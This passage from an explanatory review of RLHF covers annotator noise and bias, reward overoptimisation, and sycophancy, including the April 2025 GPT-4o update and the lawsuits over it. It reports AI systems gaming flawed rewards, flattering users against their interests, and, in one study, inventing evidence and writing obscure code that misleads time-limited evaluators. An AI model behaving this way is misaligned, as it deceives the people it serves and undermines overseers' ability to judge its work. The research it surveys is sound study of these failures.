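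The Bradley–Terry model treats differing interpretations, missing preferences and preferences made up on the spot as random error, but each needs its own remedy. If annotators understand "helpful" differently, a developer should rewrite the guidelines. If they had no preference, the developer should drop their ratings or give them less weight. The third case is harder to deal with. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who would choose answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. Repeating questions helps to find unstable ratings, but it does not reveal an annotator who consistently reads "helpful" as "informative".

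### Tests on two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for models' answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

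The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real preference. They attributed 14 to preferences made up on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader can see as either balanced or evasive. Four looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These are the researchers' interpretations, and because they examined only inconsistent cases, the proportions do not show how common ratings without a real preference are overall. In a broader count, 136 of 683 similar pairs were classed as inconsistent, but this is less convincing because in about half of the 136 the two answers were not identical and may have deserved different scores.

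The other dataset is *PluriHarms* (2026), in which annotators in the United States rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harm. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, one person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

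Averaging over many people removes some of these swings. Two versions of a question about security research had average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of the annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. But the two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. Three pairs are too few to show which result is more typical.

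Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. Both figures probably overstate the effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. For the verdicts, the researchers drew five annotators at a time. In an appendix, they report that the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts.

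The measure of consistency is also questionable. It compares the spread of a person's ratings within one topic, such as self-harm, with the spread of a random selection of their ratings. Someone who gives 90 to every prompt about self-harm therefore counts as consistent, while someone who rates a worried question as less harmful than a dangerous one may not. This might partly explain why the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. If so, the filter removes some people who draw finer distinctions along with careless ones.

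Ghafouri and colleagues concede that annotators probably judge reliably when one answer is clearly better, as in many RLHF comparisons. They expect judgements about values, such as whether a reply is politically neutral, to be less reliable. They leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model. *PluriHarms* itself found that predictions fitted to individual annotators were significantly more accurate than predictions based on consensus. That would be unlikely if the ratings were mostly noise, and it suggests that some people hold different views.

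Choosing between two answers may also be easier than giving a score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs they had scored as equally helpful. Comparisons can therefore reveal preferences that scores miss. But even a consistent preference may have little to do with the quality of the answer.

### Length, layout and confidence

The order in which annotators see the answers has a small effect on their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a 5.1% difference in preference by position and suggests that the answer people read last may make a stronger impression. The effect is much larger when models act as judges (25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude), so replacing people with a model would not solve the problem. Developers can cancel out the effect fairly easily by varying the order.

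Other biases come from features of the answers, and training can pass them on to the model. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, good openings, agreement and flattery. The preference for length is hard to separate from good judgement, because a longer answer often contains more information. In early work on summaries, length explained only part of the advantage that models trained on human feedback had over human writers.

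Lambert considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than flattery, which makes sense because a computer can count words and bullet points. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that researchers have already built length-controlled scoring because model judges prefer longer answers.

A confident tone is harder to correct for, because confidence is appropriate when the answer is right. Annotators notice the tone before they can check the facts, which is probably part of why reward models favour confident-sounding answers.

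All these biases affect comparisons in which neither answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two shown. If both are wrong and the annotator does not notice the errors, they can still choose the one with the neater layout, and the reward model learns from that choice as it would from any other.

### A taste for familiar wording

Annotators also seem to like typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this taste makes models keep giving the same few answers, a problem known as mode collapse. They cite psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

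To test this on annotators, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. They used a base model's probability for each answer as a measure of how typical it was, and modelled the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π₀(y|x) + ε.

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π₀ is the probability the base model gives that answer, α is how strongly annotators favor typical text, and ε is noise. If annotators did not care about typicality, α would be zero. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

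The pairs were matched only on correctness. The more probable answer may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case annotators had good reason to prefer it. Text to which a model assigns very low probability is often bad. So α probably measures some real quality as well as a preference for familiar text.

Any such taste has a predictable effect on training. Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty gives

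π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training just raises their starting probabilities to the power γ. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ is 5, they become 92%, 7% and 1%, so the model tells the first joke almost every time even though no annotator has said that it is funnier.

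In this case, annotators favour the statistically likely answer. Companies hire them largely because the most likely text is often not a sensible answer, yet their taste pushes the model back towards common text. A reward model that learns this bias is predicting the annotators' choices correctly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias, and that collecting more preference data does not remove it.

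The size of the effect in practice is less certain. The estimates of α use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the same taste therefore counts only a hundredth as much in the exponent. Ignoring differences in how studies scale their rewards, an α of 0.57 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would give a γ of 29.5 by the formula as written, but only about 1.3 after this correction. A γ of 29.5 would leave almost no variety, while 1.3 would hardly change the probabilities of the three jokes.

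### Do models lose variety?

There is good evidence that preference training can narrow a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which answers stayed varied through supervised fine-tuning and then became less varied during DPO. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA produced answers that all meant the same thing. Many of those questions have one true answer, which makes the result less worrying. Narrowing matters more in fiction, where models keep reusing the same names, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma.

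Fine-tuning data, as well as annotators' taste, may also reduce the variety of a model's writing. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. The loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers were more varied than the text they were meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

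Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. When asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical one, but the most typical answer to a request for several jokes is a varied set. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety.

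Asking for the probabilities may be unnecessary, since simply asking for all the answers worked about as well or better in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for all of them reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original prompt with probabilities. Both methods show that the trained model can still produce the other answers, so preference training seems to have hidden much of the variety without removing it.

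Developers can also act during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep good but rare answers in the preference data, or that reward novelty along with usefulness.

### Repairing noisy judgements

To check for unreliable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. On a job with 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They also suggest replacing vague criteria such as "high quality" with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete". These precautions are cheap and sensible, but the paper does not measure how much they improve a trained model.

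Weighting annotators by reliability has had a measurable effect. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) start with several annotators' votes on each pair of answers, with each vote going to either answer or a tie. An algorithm estimates the right verdict on each pair, then how often each annotator matches those verdicts. It uses these rates to weight the votes, estimates the verdicts again, and repeats until the estimates settle.

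The method drops pairs that now look like ties. In MultiPref, a dataset with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, the share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%. In training, the remaining pairs get more weight when reliable annotators agree on them, but an evenly split pair still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with DPO. The table shows how often the resulting models' answers beat an older GPT-4 model's on two tests, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

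| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO with simple voting | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Least confident judgements removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method adds just under 3 points on each test, and most of that comes from the reliability estimates. Removing the judgements that annotators said they were least confident in gives about half of the gain on Arena-Hard and much less on AlpacaEval 2. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the method lowered DPO's score on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%.

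The largest gains came where ordinary training had badly hurt performance. Training Llama on a set of disputed comparisons from HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen starting model, cut its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%, before correcting for response length. Reliability weighting raised it to 25.6%, which is still worse than no training. After the length correction, however, the weighted version scored 40.3%, well above the starting model's 30.3%.

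Huang and colleagues tested the method on only two datasets, one of which did not identify its annotators, and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method also assumes that each pair of responses has a correct verdict, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt for questions about values. It judges annotators' reliability by how well they agree with one another. If nearly all of them favour longer answers, the algorithm will rate them as reliable, and it will give less weight to an expert who notices an error that the others missed.

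## What happens when a model is trained hard to win approval?

Every reward model contains errors, some from its annotators and some from its limited training. Most do little harm when a developer only uses the reward model to rank ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning makes them matter more because it searches for the answers with the highest scores, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overoptimisation means training so hard on a reward model that its score keeps rising while real quality falls.

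### How a rare mistake takes over

As training moves the language model away from the kinds of answers annotators compared, the reward model's scores become less reliable, and more of the highest-scoring answers are ones the reward model overrates.

Suppose the moon-landing request has one more possible answer, a long, gushing reply that praises the child and gets the facts wrong. The starting model gives this reply 0.1% of the time and the simple answer 9.9% of the time. Annotators would rank the gushing reply no higher than the list of further requests, so its true reward is 0. But it hardly ever appeared in the comparisons, where long, friendly answers usually won, so the reward model gives it 5 and the simple answer 3. The table applies the formula for the best possible model, with a weaker KL penalty in each successive row.

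| KL penalty weight β | Simple answer | Gushing reply | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 56% | 4% | 2.12 | 1.91 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 12% | 2.83 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 34% | 3.58 | 1.88 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% | 4.94 | 0.10 |

At first most of the gain is real, because the simple answer is a hundred times more common than the gushing one. As the penalty weakens, the gushing answer's 2-point higher score comes to outweigh its rarity. A developer who looked only at the average score would see steady progress and choose the last row.

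### A model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive, because they have to check the real quality of answers repeatedly during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the results. Then they optimised a version of GPT-3 against each small reward model and checked its answers with the large one.

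The experiments used either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters, but the chosen answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two distributions is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand.

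With both methods, true reward rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gain in true reward, R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast true reward rises at first, and b how strongly the errors reduce it. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

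Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested up to 60,000. They are less sure of the other curve near the start of training, where its formula implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models withstood optimization better. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for all of them, while *b* fell smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

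Reinforcement learning also needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. A divergence that is safe with one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with the other.

Gao and colleagues discuss several causes, of which two explain most of these curves. The simpler one is luck, because choosing answers for their high scores also favours answers that the reward model has overrated by chance. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, only half of each point gained reflects better quality. This shrinks the gains but cannot make true reward fall. True reward falls only if the reward model becomes less accurate as the answers change. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT,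 the researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### How much reward a given divergence can buy

Four years later, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain for an ideal model. If training finds the best possible model under a KL penalty with weight β, then

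average reward after − average reward before = β × [KL(new, old) + KL(old, new)].

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so the formula adds the divergences in both directions. In the original moon-landing example, with three answers and β = 1, the two divergences are 0.77 and 0.63. Their sum, 1.40, equals the rise in average reward from 0.60 to 2.00. Earlier researchers had described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence, but that relationship is only an upper limit. A developer can also estimate the possible gain before training from the starting model's answers and their scores. Fewer than a thousand answers per prompt were typically enough.

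That result concerns the reward model's own score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues examine true reward by comparing an ideal model trained on it with one trained on a flawed version. If the reward model overrates an answer by 5 points, as with the gushing reply, training multiplies that answer's weight by an extra e^(5/β). This factor is 148 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.5, so the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. The damage doesn't always grow, because if the highest-scoring answer really is the best one, even extreme training will end up choosing it.

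In experiments with two small models, one for summaries and one for safe replies, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit on reward gain for a given divergence from the original model. PPO and GRPO, a related method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, achieved only a fraction of the possible gain at the same divergence. Much of the change that reinforcement learning makes to a model therefore seems not to increase reward.

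### When people approve of the wrong answer

Gao and colleagues could measure only the errors that a reward model adds to the judgements it learns from. But if people prefer a worse answer, a reward model that copies their preferences perfectly will still reward it. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

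*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when users tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

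To see whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They used these features to predict which reply people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

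They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, flattering reply that confirmed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each flattering reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who judged similar pairs mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably when the misconception was hard.

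*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies of how people respond to flattery from a model, one using hypothetical situations and the other using live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality on average than non-sycophantic ones, even though the sycophantic answers could harm their judgement. The preference is modest, but companies can easily collect ratings given right after a conversation.

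Agreement is not always a fault, since users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a sample of 299 replies, the model's verdicts matched those of the majority of human judges 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one.

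| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and a good part of it is appropriate. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. Voters there clearly favoured replies that sided with users who were wrong about moral or personal matters. This fits a conjecture by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not settle whether the conjecture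 is correct.

Hard training can amplify a weak preference. If people choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward advantage of only 0.24 points. With β at 0.1, optimal training would still multiply that answer's odds by 11.

### When does RLHF add to the flattery?

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. For the best possible model under the KL penalty,

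change in p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree with the user, where r is an answer's reward. m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Moderate training changes little if the starting model almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

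Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Say the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every correction scores 0. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in a hundred score −1, and the other is charming enough to score 4. Training changes the rate of agreement to 22% with β at 2, 28% with β at 1, and 93% with β at 0.5. A developer who tested the model after light training, with β at 2, would conclude that RLHF reduces sycophancy.

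Under light training, only the average scores matter. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward favours agreement when annotators' average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. This differs from a majority vote. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time on nine pairs and the correcting answer 95% of the time on a tenth, the average still favours correction.

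Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning while best-of-n selection reduced others.

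### Flattery from other sources

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They used three tests, which measured whether the model drops a correct answer when the user objects, whether it repeats the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table averages the sycophancy scores over the three models.

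| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Repeats the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the second and third tests came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came in OLMo 3's last stage, which used verifiable rewards. The model's tendency to repeat opinions rose from 82% to 94%, though there is no obvious reason why checking answers automatically would reward flattery.

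These results are good evidence that human comparisons are not the only cause, but they don't rule out RLHF in general as a cause. All three models learned preferences through DPO or a variant of it, without a separate reward model to optimise against, and their developers may have trained them less hard than a large company would. The demonstrations may also carry over the effects of earlier preference training. OpenAI, for example, takes some of its demonstrations from existing models, which may already have learned to flatter.

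Bhattacharjee and colleagues found two further sources of inappropriate agreement. They trained a small Llama model using another model as the judge, with rules that stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained under rules that played those values down. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect and required no training. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

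### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known case of sycophancy involved several of these sources at once. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on 24 April 2025, and it reached all users by the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

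OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

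Adding a new training signal can make a model more flattering even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the main signal's share drops to 60%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training will start to favour it. These figures are invented, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor any measurement of how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment.

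The checks before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, and then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the test results and released the update because users had responded well.

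The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users rate flattery too highly, a more flattering model will also do well in the trial.

OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

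In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In a longer account on 2 May, it said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the user trial looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

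Some later steps fit these promises. According to Digitalic's *Sycophancy*, OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and the contractors on Project Lily mark flattery as a fault.

### The lawsuits

GPT-4o is also the subject of lawsuits over deaths and other harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT went along with his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. In 2026, Digitalic described the case as heading for a jury. A woman in California alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him harass her, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*.

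By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated proceeding in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Some plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement in May 2024. On 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of concealing safety risks.

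In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in a state court, but the judge found the two cases different enough to continue side by side. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

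The April 2025 update can explain only a small part of what these suits describe, because it was in use for a few days and many of the conversations went on for months. The plaintiffs mainly challenge how GPT-4o behaved the rest of the time, when OpenAI considered it more balanced.

### What the countermeasures achieve

The KL penalty is the usual defence against overoptimisation, but in tests by Gao and colleagues it worked much like stopping the training early. At any given divergence, the small reward model's score was higher with the penalty, but true reward was about the same. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early can still prevent a lot of harm, as the example of the gushing reply shows, but it is hard to know when to stop because the small model's score doesn't show when true reward starts to fall.

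Another defence is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if the models' errors average out to zero, the true reward lost to those errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Using four models instead of one would roughly halve the guaranteed maximum loss. They cite experiments by Coste and colleagues (2023) in which averaging reduced overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that it did not eliminate the problem. The proof does not cover errors that all the reward models share. If annotators like flattery, every reward model trained on their choices will tend to reward it, and averaging will not remove that bias.

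Developers can also collect fresh comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model stays accurate on the answers the model now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward is higher by

b d ln k.

Four rounds would add about 1.4bd. The paper derives this figure from simplifying assumptions, including that a and b stay the same in every round, and does not test it. It also describes errors that appear as the model moves away from its training comparisons. New comparisons from people with the same taste for flattery would not correct that taste.

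For sycophancy, it may be more effective to change the reward directly. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed, and then had Claude 2's reward model score the replies. Best-of-n selection with these scores gave less sycophantic answers than selection with the ordinary scores, but a much larger improvement was possible. On the hardest misconceptions, selecting from 4,096 replies by a model told to flatter gave a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% of the time with a perfect judge of truth.

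Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing answers that agree with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from adding to sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not test the method themselves, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who used a similar penalty to reduce sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained hard against an unreliable one may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

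Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could change the comparisons by recruiting a more representative group of annotators, checking how often the preferred answer agrees with a false claim, and giving such cases less weight. The low figures for Community Alignment make this plausible, but nobody in that study trained a model on rebalanced data.

Direct tests for sycophancy would probably have given OpenAI a clearer warning than its testers' unease did. A developer needs several such tests, because a model can improve on one and get worse on another. SmolLM3's final version was less likely than its base version to give up a correct answer under pressure (its score fell from 66% to 43%), but it did more to protect the user's self-image (its score rose from 41% to 75%).

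## What can be done when people cannot judge the answers?

A test for sycophancy works only if its makers know which answers are right. An annotator judging a long program or a difficult medical question may not know, and may be unable to find out in the time available. Training then rewards whatever looks right to the annotator. On easy tasks, answers that look right usually are, but this becomes less true as tasks get harder, and reinforcement learning can teach the model to give wrong answers that look right.

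OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to have a grip. The evaluators could not tell the difference because they could not judge depth from the video. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

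### Evaluators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

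The researchers trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

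Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved of their answers more often. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
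| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing, although they had not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

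The models invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and after training it was more persuasive. One trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, which persuaded an evaluator to accept its wrong answer. The trained models also wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. These were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

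### Was the experiment fair?

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that flaws in the training set-up caused much of this. The critics examined the code and found that the model had seen only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model usually could not learn to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the passage at all and could not recognise a right answer, which left little except persuasive writing to reward.

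The critics repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of its prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

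They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they tested only one of the three set-ups. According to ICLR Blogposts, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators cannot check everything either. That fairly describes many annotators, but the paper had presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and had not mentioned the missing passages.

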